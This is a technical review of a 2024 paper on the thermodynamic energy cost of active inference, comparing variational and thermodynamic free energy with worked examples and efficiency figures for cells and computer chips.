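# The energy cost of active inference: the 2024 paper by Chris Fields, Adam Goldstein and Lars Sandved-Smith

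## Two meanings of free energy, and the view that one takes care of the other

Active inference is a theory of perception and action. It holds that an agent constantly predicts what it will sense, and that when its sensations don't match the prediction, it can either change its beliefs or act on the world to make them match. The neuroscientist Karl Friston built the theory on a broader mathematical claim, the free energy principle, which he proposed in the mid-2000s as an account of the brain. Researchers have since applied the principle to immune systems, growing embryos, social networks and robots.

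Prediction takes energy, but most models of active inference leave that energy out. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith set out to include it in *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit*, published in the journal *Entropy* in July 2024. They ask how much energy an agent needs for its predictions, how that energy enters the agent, and which agents can control the supply. The paper is theoretical, with no experiments or simulations.

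Chris Fields is a biophysicist who models living systems with tools from quantum information theory. He has worked with the biologist Michael Levin and the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University since 2014. Adam Goldstein, who gives an Oxford physiology department as his address, co-founded the travel company Hipmunk and then researched cell signalling in Levin's laboratory. He later co-founded the AI alignment company Softmax, whose *Who we are* page now lists him as a board member and founder emeritus. Lars Sandved-Smith, of Monash University in Melbourne, works on consciousness. In *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action* (2021), Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues used active inference to model how people notice and steer their own attention.

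### The statistical quantity

The free energy principle is about "things". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a thing as a set of states with a boundary that separates it from everything else. All interaction between the thing and its surroundings passes through this boundary, which is called a Markov blanket. For an animal, the boundary is roughly its sense organs and muscles. According to the principle, anything that keeps such a boundary over time will look to an outside observer as if it held beliefs about its surroundings and acted on them. Rocks also count as things, so something can look this way without actually having beliefs.

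The encyclopedia entry also describes a long dispute over whether anyone could falsify the principle. According to the entry, the principle is mathematics, so researchers can falsify only the specific models they build with it. The principle alone therefore cannot determine how many joules a brain uses. That requires a physical assumption, and the argument over energy is mostly about which assumption to add.

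An active inference agent is a system that fits this description. Ideally it would keep its surprise low, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives to an observation. To compute that probability, though, the agent would have to add up every possible cause of what it senses, which is hopeless for any realistic world. So it works with a substitute, variational free energy (VFE). Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, writes VFE in two equivalent ways. With q(s) for the agent's current belief about the hidden state s of the world, p(s) for its prior belief, and o for the observation, they come to:

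VFE = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E[ln p(o|s)]

VFE = −ln p(o) + KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. E is an average over the belief q. The first line is complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation. VFE works as a substitute for surprise because, as the second line shows, it equals the surprise plus a term that cannot be negative. It is therefore never smaller than the surprise, and the two are equal exactly when the agent holds the correct posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes.

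For example, a rabbit in its burrow thinks it equally likely that there is or isn't a fox outside. Then it hears a twig snap. The probability of a snap is 0.9 if there is a fox and 0.1 if there isn't. Each belief the rabbit could now hold about the fox has a variational free energy, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one bit is 0.693 nats).

| Belief that there is a fox | Complexity | Accuracy | VFE |
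|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the prior, unchanged) | 0 | −1.204 | 1.204 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 | −0.765 | 0.847 |
| 0.9 (the exact posterior) | 0.368 | −0.325 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 (certainty) | 0.693 | −0.105 | 0.799 |

The rabbit's model gave the snap an overall probability of 0.5, so the surprise is ln 2, or 0.693. This is the lowest value free energy can take, and the exact posterior reaches it. A rabbit that ignores the twig keeps complexity at zero but explains the noise badly. A rabbit that becomes certain explains the noise best, but its belief moves further from the prior than the evidence warrants.

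### The physical quantity

Thermodynamic free energy (TFE) is the energy in a system that can do work, such as the energy in blood sugar or a charged battery. Physicists measure it in joules. Its best-known form, Helmholtz free energy, is the total energy minus temperature times entropy. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, illustrate it with a box of gas. If all the molecules move to the left, they can drive a turbine, but if the same energy takes the form of random motion, only part of it is usable because nobody knows where the molecules are or where they are going.

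One link between information and energy is well understood. Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston (2013), in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, explain it with an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, which is simplest with a single atom. The atom is in either the left or the right half of a box. A piston pushes it into the right half, which leaves one fewer yes-or-no question about where it is. The push takes work, and the box must release that work as heat to stay at the same temperature. Erasing a bit of computer memory is the same operation, because the bit ends up as 0 whatever it was before. This releases heat of at least the Boltzmann constant times the temperature times ln 2, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Fields and colleagues state it a little more broadly, as the least energy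 needed to resolve the value of one bit.

The limit converts bits to joules, but only for bits that a physical device erases. The table above includes no temperature or device. Its figure of 0.693 nats would be the same whether a rabbit, a laptop or a student with a pencil did the inference, though the three would use very different amounts of energy.

The two quantities share a name because they have a similar mathematical form. Gottwald and Braun point out that people call almost anything "free energy" if it consists of an energy term plus or minus a constant times an entropy. VFE has that form if one calls the improbability of a state its "energy". Machine-learning researchers introduced VFE to make Bayesian inference tractable, with no interest in heat or work. Sengupta and colleagues also distinguish the two, writing that VFE depends on the beliefs that a brain's physical states encode,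 whereas Helmholtz free energy depends on the physical states themselves.

### The argument that good inference is cheap inference

Sengupta and colleagues then make a good case for connecting the two meanings. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. In the standard budget that they cite, for a neuron that fires four times a second on average, 47 per cent of the energy goes on nerve impulses and around 40 per cent on the receptors at synapses (later measurements attributed less to the impulses and more to the synapses). Because signalling uses so much energy, there has been strong evolutionary pressure to do less of it. Prediction can reduce signalling, because if higher regions of the brain already predict the input from the eyes, lower regions need to pass on only the errors. Sengupta and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which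 volunteers watched dots that moved either randomly or together. When the dots moved together, predictions from higher visual areas appeared to suppress activity in the first visual area of the cortex. The study measured brain activity rather than energy use, but given the energy budget, less activity probably means less energy use.

The formal part of the case is what they call the complexity minimisation lemma. It applies when a few physical variables in the brain, such as the concentrations of certain molecules in a cell, encode a belief and nothing outside fixes the values of those variables. According to the lemma, minimising the complexity of the belief then also minimises the Helmholtz free energy of the system that encodes it.

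The proof begins with a standard result from thermodynamics. A closed system at constant temperature, left alone, settles into equilibrium, where its free variables take the values that minimize Helmholtz free energy. Sengupta and colleagues then imagine a brain that goes without sensory input for long enough to settle in this way. Its variables come to rest at values that minimize its Helmholtz free energy.

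Sengupta and colleagues next identify the prior, which is a belief in the absence of data, with whatever the variables encode at rest. With no observation to explain, the accuracy term drops out of the formula for VFE, leaving only complexity. Complexity cannot go below zero, and it reaches zero when the belief equals the prior, as it does at rest. The same physical state therefore minimises both quantities, which completes the proof. They conclude that common, expected brain states use little energy and that rare excursions from them use more.

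If this view is right, a modeller doesn't need to treat energy use separately, because an agent that minimises VFE already uses energy efficiently. Energy then only has to appear in the model as something the agent senses, which active inference can already represent. Gottwald and Braun describe how modellers in this field represent homeostasis, the body's regulation of quantities like blood sugar within a range. These modellers give the agent a probability distribution over its future sensations in which healthy values are likely. Low blood sugar is then an improbable observation, and the agent looks for actions that will correct it, such as eating. Food becomes a preferred observation, like a comfortable temperature.

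Fields and colleagues object to treating food as one preference among many. They argue that such a model can hardly distinguish an agent that solves problems to get fuel from one that solves them for some other reason, and that it cannot represent how a shortage of fuel changes what the agent attends to or plans. A simulated rabbit that fails to eat will register surprise, but it will keep calculating at full speed.

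### How far the lemma reaches

The proof covers only a brain with no input, where the two quantities share a minimum. It does not follow that they rise together away from that point, since two functions with the same minimum can have quite different slopes. In their remarks on the lemma, Sengupta and colleagues write that one can associate complexity with metabolic cost "in the sense that they share the same minimum". A page later they drop the qualification and write that minimising complexity minimises metabolic cost. To support that claim, they would need to show that a more complex belief always takes more energy, which the lemma does not do.

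The resting brain also poses a difficulty, because a living neuron at rest is far from equilibrium. It constantly runs a pump to keep sodium out and potassium in, and Sengupta and colleagues themselves name this pump as the dominant use of energy when there is no signalling. At equilibrium the gradients would be gone and the cell would be dead. Sengupta and colleagues allow for this by adding that the brain may reach "at least a nonequilibrium steady state", but the thermodynamic result in the first step of the proof applies to closed systems at equilibrium. A steady state that depends on a constant supply of glucose is neither closed nor at equilibrium.

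Even if every nat of complexity does take energy, the belief with the lowest VFE is not the one that takes the least energy once there is something to observe. When the twig snaps, the belief that would take the least energy is the unchanged one, 0.5, which has zero complexity but the highest VFE in the table. The belief with the lowest VFE is 0.9, and it has 0.368 nats of complexity that the rabbit could have avoided by ignoring the noise. Sengupta and colleagues do not really deny this. They claim that an efficient brain avoids needless complexity *for a given level of accuracy*. That claim is reasonable, and it is informative in a rich model, where many beliefs explain the data equally well. It is empty in the rabbit's case, because each level of accuracy belongs to exactly one belief.

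Fields and colleagues summarise this work more loosely. They write that the 2013 paper showed that any active inference agent minimises the TFE its computations require "when it minimizes prediction errors", because accurate predictions spare the agent changes of state that use energy. But prediction error belongs to the accuracy half of VFE. Sengupta and colleagues link the metabolic saving to the other half, complexity, which increases when a rabbit revises its belief to reduce its error. It is a little odd that a paper written to correct the earlier view credits it with more than its proof shows.

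Most of the looser claim holds if we look at learning instead of single observations. Suppose there is a fox outside nine nights out of ten, and the rabbit eventually learns this, so that its prior is now 0.9. When the twig snaps, its belief only has to move to 0.988, and complexity is 0.066 nats instead of 0.368. On a quiet night its belief has to move further, down to 0.5, and complexity is 0.511 nats. Averaged over both kinds of night, complexity falls from 0.368 to 0.146 nats and VFE from 0.693 to 0.471. So an agent that learns its surroundings, or moves to surroundings that suit what it already expects, lowers both complexity and VFE. This is probably what Sengupta and colleagues have in mind when they conclude that organisms seek out sensations that conform to their priors. But these reductions are in nats. Whether the agent also uses fewer joules depends on the hardware, and learning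 itself uses energy that this calculation leaves out.

### Other ways to connect the two

Gottwald and Braun give the general condition under which VFE and the physical formula coincide, which is that the function the belief is fitted to must be a Boltzmann factor, a state's weight in statistical physics based on its energy. Kenny works out what this would mean for a brain by imagining a population of neurons in contact with a heat bath. Left alone, the population's microscopic states follow the Boltzmann distribution p. A stimulus then fixes the states of the sensory neurons and holds the population in another distribution, q. This raises the population's thermodynamic free energy above its equilibrium value by the divergence of q from p (in units of the Boltzmann constant times temperature), and the population would give off that excess as heat if it relaxed. Since the stimulus has fixed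 the observed part of the population, the same divergence is by definition a VFE.

This identity holds if the microscopic states of the neurons are the hidden states in the agent's model, and if the equilibrium physics of the tissue is the agent's model of the world. Sengupta and colleagues explicitly reject the first condition when they distinguish what a brain state represents from what it physically is. Kenny calls his section speculative and tells readers they may skip it. He also complains that Friston's early writings often conflate the two free energies, which has confused many readers and is unnecessary for active inference.

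Kenny's identity and the account of Sengupta and colleagues agree before any observation but disagree from the first one on, as the rabbit example shows. On Kenny's assumptions, the excess physical energy corresponds to the whole of VFE, complexity and accuracy together. The unchanged prior then has an excess of 1.204 units and the posterior only 0.693, so the updated belief is physically favoured, and the tissue would release about 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules in reaching it. Sengupta and colleagues count complexity alone, which reverses the order and gives the prior the lower energy cost.

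Neither account gives a rate of energy use, either. Kenny's excess is an amount of stored energy, which doesn't determine how much power the brain uses to maintain its state. Gottwald and Braun raise a related problem for a different family of models, which measure the resources a decision-maker spends on deliberation by the distance between its first and last beliefs. They object that this measure ignores everything in between and gives a modeller no way to weigh time, memory and power against one another. Complexity is a distance of this sort, so the objection applies to it too. Two devices could make the same update from 0.5 to 0.9 with one using a million times as much energy as the other.

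In *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) still rely on the link between complexity and metabolic cost to motivate a comparison of three learning rules for artificial neural networks. The Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. The other two are backpropagation, the standard method in machine learning, and a more brain-like alternative to it. On three sets of video clips with sound, the Hebbian networks generally kept less information about the input for each unit of information useful to the task than sparse networks trained by the other two rules, but they were slightly less accurate on some of the sets. Backpropagation came close in a shallow network whose connections could not be negative.

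The theoretical step from this measure to metabolism is shaky. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith argue that minimising VFE limits the entropy of a network's internal states and thereby its baseline energy needs. But entropy enters their formula for VFE with a minus sign, so, other things equal, minimising VFE favours broader beliefs with more entropy. They are careful to call the measure a proxy for how a network allocates its resources and to say that it does not directly measure biological energy use, and they did not measure energy use in the study.

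## What a physical agent must pay, according to the paper

None of these accounts covers how energy gets into an agent. Fields and colleagues approach that question through the choice between describing a system as physics and describing it as computation, which every modeller makes, often without noticing.

Fields and colleagues describe an agent as a physical system that takes in fuel, gives off heat and stays near a steady state far from equilibrium, and also as a computer running a procedure that minimises variational free energy (VFE). A pocket calculator adding 2 and 3 can likewise be described as doing arithmetic or as a chip with currents running through it. A fixed rule for reading voltages as numbers links the calculator's two descriptions, so reading the voltages at the start and doing the sum by hand gives the same answer as letting the circuit run and reading the voltages at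 the end. For an agent, the Landauer limit connects the physics to the computation, because it sets a maximum number of bits for any flow of energy across the agent's boundary.

Either description is complete if the modeller counts everything that crosses the boundary, but modellers rarely do. Instead, they call one part of the system computation and treat the rest as infrastructure. A model of a rabbit might take sights and sounds as inputs and hopping as the output, and leave out the gut. Biologists likewise separate a cell's signalling from its metabolism, and programmers specify what software takes in and returns but leave the power supply to the hardware.

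Fields and colleagues argue that such a model is incomplete until it includes the flow of fuel and waste heat. Acting on the environment takes energy, by the Landauer limit. They assume that the agent and its environment together form an isolated system, so the energy must come from the environment and enter across the boundary. Some of the boundary's states must therefore carry fuel in and heat out. This is hard to dispute, since even the fat a rabbit lives off when it isn't eating came from grass it ate earlier. This is a requirement for a complete model, though, and someone who only wants to predict which way the rabbit will run can still leave out its digestion.

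### The boundary as a set of bits

To include an agent's energy supply, Fields and colleagues need a smallest unit that their model doesn't divide any further. Dividing the agent into one component that computes and another that supplies power leads to an infinite regress. Each component has its own boundary and is part of the other's environment, so the modeller has to explain again how energy gets into the component that computes. Fields and colleagues define the smallest unit using quantum theory, which describes the interaction between any two systems in the same way, whatever their structure.

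In quantum theory, an agent S and its environment E count as distinct systems only if they are not entangled. When two systems are entangled, neither has a definite state of its own, and measurements on one are not independent of measurements on the other. If S and E are distinct, the state of the pair is just the state of S together with the state of E, written |SE⟩ = |S⟩|E⟩. In this quantum version, the free energy principle reduces to what Fields and colleagues call a "truism", that systems must stay unentangled to be distinguishable.

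Everything that S and E do to each other passes through the boundary. Fields and colleagues adopt the holographic principle, an idea from the physics of gravity, according to which an outside observer can learn about a system only what crosses its boundary. For a finite system this is a finite amount of information, so they represent the boundary as N qubits. A qubit is the quantum version of a bit, a system that gives one of two answers when someone measures it. Fields, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems*, describe the interaction as a matter of taking turns. S sets the qubits and E reads them, then E sets them and S reads them, so that the actions of one are the sensations of the other. The qubits themselves are a theoretical device and belong to neither side. The 2021 paper writes the energy of the interaction as

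H = β k_B T × (α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … + α_N M_N)

Each M is a yes-or-no question about one qubit, answered by +1 or −1. The α's are weights that add up to 1, k_B is the Boltzmann constant, T is temperature, and β is at least ln 2 and is larger for less efficient systems.

A yes-or-no question has meaning only relative to a standard. Suppose S sets a qubit to "up" along its own vertical axis. If E reads the qubit along the same axis, it always gets "up", but if E's axis is at right angles to S's, it gets "up" or "down" at random. The axis is a reference frame, and a physical object or process that provides one is a quantum reference frame (QRF). Metre sticks, clocks and the Earth's gravitational field are the standard laboratory examples.

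An observer can't use a metre stick without some internal way of representing length, so Fields and colleagues place quantum reference frames (QRFs) inside the observer. They also extend the term to cover the whole process by which a system measures and sets a particular group of qubits, which they call a sector. A rabbit's hearing would be, very roughly, a QRF for the sector that carries sound.

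### Atomic systems and the first theorem

Two QRFs commute if the order in which a system uses them makes no difference, but some pairs don't commute. For example, if a physicist measures an electron's spin vertically, then horizontally, then vertically again, the last result may differ from the first because the horizontal measurement disturbed the vertical spin. A single quantum process cannot implement two QRFs that don't commute, so a system that has both must consist of at least two parts with a boundary between them. These parts have different environments because each part's environment includes the other.

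The paper's Definition 1 describes an atomic system as one "that can be represented as implementing a single QRF", and any other system is composite. The term does not refer to atoms. Several QRFs that commute can count as one combined QRF, so an atomic system may still measure many things at once.

Whether a system is atomic is partly up to the modeller, because an outside observer cannot determine which QRFs the system implements. Fields and colleagues noted in 2021 that no general procedure can settle this question for an arbitrary system. A modeller might therefore treat a bacterium as atomic in one study and as composite in another. But a system with QRFs that don't commute cannot be atomic in any model.

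According to Theorem 1, an atomic system acquires all the thermodynamic free energy it needs from its environment through its single QRF. The proof is short:

1. By definition, everything that happens inside an atomic system implements its one QRF, Q.
2. Q acts on the whole boundary, turning the state that the system has just measured into the state that it sets next.
3. All the energy that the system needs must cross the boundary, so it must come in through Q.

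Nearly all of this follows from the definition, since a system with only one interface must take in its energy through that interface. The physical content is in the third step, which relies on the conservation of energy and would hold equally for a classical system with one interface. *The Free Energy Principle drives neuromorphic development* (2022) had already stated in words that all the free energy a system acquires and all the waste heat it gives off must cross its Markov blanket.

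The theorem also depends on counting the intake of fuel as something a QRF does. In *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness*, an earlier paper in the same framework, a system has to "burn" some of the bits it receives to power the recording of the others, and no QRF can take the burned bits as input. To the system they are only random noise, like a heat bath. If fuel is treated this way, energy enters through bits that no QRF reads, and Theorem 1 would be false. The 2024 paper makes it true by letting Q cover the entire boundary, fuel included.

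The theorem gives modellers a rule, though it reveals little about agents. At the lowest level of a model, energy has to come in through the same process that handles the data, not through a separate one.

### The cost formula

How much energy that process needs is the subject of the paper's main formula:

Ξ(Q) = f(n) β k_B T

Ξ(Q) is the energy that the QRF uses, and n is the number of qubits in its sector, which is the whole boundary for an atomic system. The function f(n) counts the bits that the system irreversibly writes or changes while processing those n qubits. It is at least n and never falls as n rises. Each of those bits takes β k_B T of energy, where T is the effective temperature of the surroundings. The smallest possible β is ln 2, which makes the energy per bit equal to the Landauer limit.

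The lower limit, f(n) = n, applies to a system whose internal workings are purely quantum. Such a process is reversible, so it erases nothing and need not give off heat. The system needs energy only for the last step, when it writes its results onto the n qubits of the boundary. *Minimal physicalism* likewise describes quantum computation as energetically free.

Fully irreversible classical computation is at the other extreme, with every step taking energy in proportion to the bits it writes. The paper's example is a binary tree, which combines bits in pairs, level by level. In plain-text copies, its formula can be read as either (n/2) log₂ n or n² log₂ n. The first is probably the right one, and it gives the number of operations in a network that pairs off all n bits at each of log₂ n levels. An ordinary tree needs fewer operations than that, because each level has half as many bits as the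 one before. Reducing 1,024 bits to one takes only 1,023 operations.

This example uses an atomic system with a boundary of 1,024 bits at 310 K, about body temperature, where the Landauer limit is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The last column uses a β ten times the minimum, roughly the paper's figure for molecular switches that run on ATP or GTP, two of the cell's chemical fuels.

| Processing | f(1,024) | Energy at minimum β | Energy at ten times minimum β |
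|---|---|---|---|
| Fully reversible | 1,024 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁸ J | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁷ J |
| Binary tree, (n/2) log₂ n | 5,120 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ J |

The tree uses five times as much energy as the reversible process, and this ratio rises slowly with size, reaching ten at about a million bits. (If the formula were n² log₂ n, the figures for the tree would be 2,048 times higher.) These energy figures are for one round of measuring and acting. The formula doesn't include time, so calculating power also requires the number of rounds per second. At a thousand rounds a second, the tree at minimum β would use 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts.

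The formula doesn't contain VFE either. In the formula, the energy an agent uses depends on how many bits it handles and how it handles them, not on its beliefs. When the twig snaps, a rabbit that moves its belief from 0.5 to 0.9 uses exactly as much energy as one that runs the same computation and ends up back at 0.5. To represent the energy that Fields and colleagues say accurate predictions save, f would have to depend on how surprising the input is as well as on how many bits it has.

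The 2024 formula also doesn't match the 2021 one. The weights in the 2021 formula add up to 1, so the energy for the whole interaction is at most β k_B T, however many qubits the boundary has, while the 2024 formula gives β k_B T for every bit. The two can agree if the 2021 β grows with the size of the boundary, but then β isn't the same quantity in both papers, and a reader can't carry its values from one to the other.

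### Separating fuel from data

An atomic system must take in energy through the same qubits it uses to observe the world, and Fields and colleagues argue that it takes an equal share from each. In the binary tree at minimum β, each of the 1,024 bits must supply five times the Landauer limit, or fifty times with the less efficient switches.

A measurement that exchanges more energy disturbs its object more, and an action that releases more energy puts more noise into the environment. An agent that is less efficient internally therefore interferes more with whatever it is trying to observe, as if a rabbit had to get its calories from the sounds it was listening to.

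The remedy is to split the QRF into two parts, one for a data sector of the boundary and one for a fuel sector that shares no qubits with it. Ideally, the data bits then carry only the Landauer minimum and the fuel bits supply all the energy above it. The fuel sector has a much larger β, which measures inefficiency elsewhere but here measures how much energy each bit brings in. The two parts commute because they act on different qubits, so a split system can still be atomic. By the paper's second theorem, an atomic system cannot control its own energy supply.

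Suppose the system in the example sets aside 100 of its 1,024 bits for data and keeps its total energy use at 5,120 units, where one unit is the Landauer limit. Before the split, those 100 bits carried 500 units, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. Afterwards they carry 100 units, or 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so the system disturbs what it is observing with a fifth of the energy. The other 924 bits, which serve as fuel, take up the difference, rising from 5 units each to 5.43. With a β ten times the minimum, the energy on each data bit falls from 50 units to 1, while the energy on each fuel bit rises from 50 to about 55.

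In exchange, the agent gives up 924 bits that could have carried information about its surroundings. The example probably overstates this loss, because an agent that reads only 100 bits also has less to compute. By the same binary-tree formula, processing 100 bits takes about 332 units, so the fuel sector could be much smaller.

Fields and colleagues see this arrangement in both technology and biology. Transistors have separate connections for power, which lets them respond to weak signals without adding much noise. Cells have one set of molecular pathways for signalling and another for metabolism. Animals have sense organs and a gut, and plants have separate systems for sensing light and for getting energy from it. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*, a later paper, compares the fuel sector to the power supply and cooling system of a laptop.

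A modeller can also keep β the same everywhere and give the two sectors different temperatures. In the example, the fuel bits would need an effective temperature of about 1,700 K while the data bits stayed at 310 K. This describes any system that gets its energy from an unusually energy-rich part of its environment, such as sunlight, sugar or mains electricity. For sunlight the temperature is fairly literal, since the surface of the Sun is at about 5,800 K. Sugar in the gut is no hotter than the gut, so its "temperature" can only stand for how concentrated the energy is. Fields and colleagues think organisms typically combine the two strategies, absorbing energy-rich resources through specialised parts of the body.

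Fields and colleagues credit the idea of the split to *Representing measurement as a thermodynamic symmetry breaking*, which Fields wrote with James Glazebrook in 2020. The symmetry is the interchangeability of the qubits on the boundary, and a system breaks it by treating some of them differently from others. The 2021 paper divided the boundary into three sectors: one for the part of the environment that the agent observes, one for its memory, and one that it doesn't observe, which supplies the other two with energy and takes away their waste heat. Fields returned to the symmetry in *The free energy principle induces compartmentalization* (2024), which the paper cites for the claim that breaking it has no natural classical formulation. The transistor raises a doubt about that claim, because engineers were putting power and signals on separate wires long before anyone described the practice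 in quantum terms.

The argument for the split also has a gap. Fields and colleagues derive the equal shares from the symmetry, arguing that swapping qubits on the boundary only swaps their labels and leaves the interaction unchanged. But relabelling the terms of a sum never changes the sum, even if the terms are unequal, so the equal shares are an additional assumption about the weights. In the 2021 formula the weights can differ from one qubit to the next, so an undivided agent could already draw most of its energy from a few qubits and leave the rest almost undisturbed.

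It is also unclear whether the split into sectors changes anything physical. In 2021, Fields and colleagues described it as "functional or semantic". It depends on what the agent does with the bits, it does not change the interaction, and the environment cannot detect it. Such a split could not reduce how much the agent disturbs its environment. Yet they also wrote that the split allocates energy differently to different sectors, which would be a physical change that the environment could in principle detect. The 2024 argument depends on the split being physical in this way. But then the fuel sector is a fact about how the system is built, like the power lead on a laptop, and a modeller has to find it by examining the system rather than choose its boundary.

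## Whether the cost estimates hold for cells and computers

The cost formula holds for any β of at least ln 2, so it doesn't depend on how efficient real devices are. But calculating the cost in joules requires a value for β, and Fields and colleagues suggest some. They write that contemporary semiconductors approach the Landauer limit, as do some molecular switches that don't run on ATP or GTP, such as rhodopsin, the light-sensitive protein in the eye. They put switches that do run on ATP or GTP at about ten times the limit.

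The claim about semiconductors is wrong by at least four orders of magnitude. Whitelam (2026), in *Evolutionary design of thermodynamic logic gates and their heat emission*, puts a simple logic operation in CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, at 10⁴ to 10⁶ k_BT, compared with the Landauer limit of 0.69 k_BT. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules for fetching one bit from main memory, which is 1.7 billion times the limit. They estimate that CMOS could become roughly 200 times more efficient than it was in 2023. Even then, each transistor switch would need at least ten times the limit to keep random heat from flipping too many bits.

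Running the chips more slowly would not close the gap. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (Shimizu, Chida and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a cell of DRAM, the usual main memory of a computer. The cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. The researchers counted single electrons as they erased the bit, and gave the cell as long as it needed to settle. The heat always exceeded the limit, and the efficiency fell further as they made errors rarer. A memory that can reach the limit has two stable states, one for 0 and one for 1, but a DRAM cell has only one. A stored bit is therefore a charge held away from equilibrium, and it gives off heat as soon as erasure begins. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same constraint in many other circuits.

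Cells come much closer to the Landauer limit. *Omnipresent Maxwell's demons orchestrate information management in living cells* reports that splitting one ATP molecule in the bacterium *E. coli* releases about 20 k_BT, enough to erase about 30 bits at the limit. A switch that uses one ATP per bit therefore uses about 30 times the minimum, so the 2024 paper's estimate of ten times is a little low. *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues, 2017) compares protein synthesis with the least energy any physical process would need to order the amino acids correctly. Choosing one of 20 amino acids takes at least 1.24 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and the cell uses four ATP, or 3.17 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

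| Operation | Multiple of the minimum | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an amino acid to a protein | 26 | Kempes and colleagues |
| Copying one letter of DNA | 165 | Kempes and colleagues |
| Simple logic operation on a chip | 14,000 to 1.4 million | Whitelam |
| Signalling at a synapse | 100,000 to 100 million | Kempes and colleagues |
| Fetching a bit from main memory | 1.7 billion | Ho and colleagues |

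So the paper ranks chips and molecular machinery in the wrong order. The figures for cells depend on what one counts as the computation. The factor of 26 is for a single ribosome, which builds proteins. Kempes and colleagues also calculated the energy per amino acid for whole cells, counting only the proteins that let a cell grow and divide. This energy was more than ten times higher in the smallest bacteria than in the largest, because most of the proteins the smallest bacteria make replace damaged ones. But no plausible way of counting would bring a chip down to the level of a ribosome. Active inference began as a theory of the brain, so the figure for synapses matters most. A modeller who took β from the paper's remark about ATP would underestimate the energy a synapse uses by a factor of at least 10,000.

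Whitelam's simulations also bear on the paper's advice to separate fuel from data. Laboratory devices that approach the limit usually don't include the cameras and processors that control them, so Whitelam simulated a small network of noisy components that included its own controller. A genetic algorithm selected networks that erased a bit reliably with little total heat, and the best gave off 77 k_BT. When the algorithm instead selected for low heat from the bit alone, the bit absorbed 8 k_BT on average, but the whole device gave off 2,387 k_BT. Heat can therefore be moved away from the data, as Fields and colleagues propose, but in this case the total rose 31-fold, an increase that their argument for the split doesn't include.

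### A laptop that rewrites its whole memory

Fields and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Fields and Levin, *Metabolic limits on classical information processing by biological cells*, for their efficiency figures. That paper is mainly about whether cells have enough energy for all their information processing to be classical, meaning that it follows ordinary rather than quantum physics. The April 2021 preprint gives no efficiency for rhodopsin or for ATP-driven switches. It does include one calculation about a computer, in which computing with 32 gigabytes at 2.3 gigahertz takes at least 1.7 watts at body temperature. Fields and Levin call this roughly 80 per cent of the rated power of a commercial processor.

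That would make the rating about 2.1 watts. The cited processor, the Intel Core i3-7020U, is a laptop chip that Intel rates at 15 watts, so the right figure is about 11 per cent.

The 1.7-watt figure is a bigger problem. To get it, Fields and Levin assume that the computer rewrites all 32 gigabytes (256 billion bits) of its memory 2.3 billion times a second, which no computer does. At the energy per memory access that Ho and colleagues give, this would take about three gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. The memory is also in separate chips, which the processor's power rating doesn't cover. The processor itself has a 3-megabyte cache, and rewriting that on every cycle would take at least 0.17 milliwatts, about 1/90,000 of the rating.

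### Erasing, storing and reading

Fields and Levin justify the assumption by saying that a classical computer updates its whole state on each cycle, "independently of how many bits in the string change their values". Landauer's principle doesn't work like that. Kempes and colleagues give the modern form, for a memory whose states all have the same energy:

minimum work = k_B T × (entropy before − entropy after)

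The entropy here measures uncertainty about what the memory contains, in nats. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of ln 2, and a bit that is certainly 0 has none, so resetting a random bit to 0 takes at least k_BT ln 2 of energy. If a bit is only stored, its entropy doesn't change and the minimum energy is zero.

Reading has no minimum energy requirement either. A computer that copies a bit onto a blank one loses no information, because it can use the original to turn the copy back into a blank. It has to release heat only if it later wipes the copy without using the original. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) describes an experiment by Orlov and colleagues, who copied and "uncopied" a bit in a simple memory element at up to about 15 megahertz while releasing less heat than the Landauer limit. Nobody had yet shown such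 a reduction in a whole computer.

The idea that every operation requires a minimum amount of energy is older than Landauer's principle. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) traces it to a 1949 lecture in which John von Neumann put the minimum at k_BT ln 2 for each "elementary act of information". Landauer instead tied the minimum to operations that cannot be undone.

The entropy form also affects the 2024 paper's formula, which sets a minimum of k_BT ln 2 for every bit the agent writes on its boundary. A bit that is 1 nine times out of ten has an entropy of only 0.325 nats, so a device suited to those odds could erase it using less than half the energy of the Landauer limit. The paper's minimum is therefore too high for predictable bits. Correcting it would strengthen the paper's argument, because the formula would then show that an agent needs less energy as its surroundings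 become more predictable.

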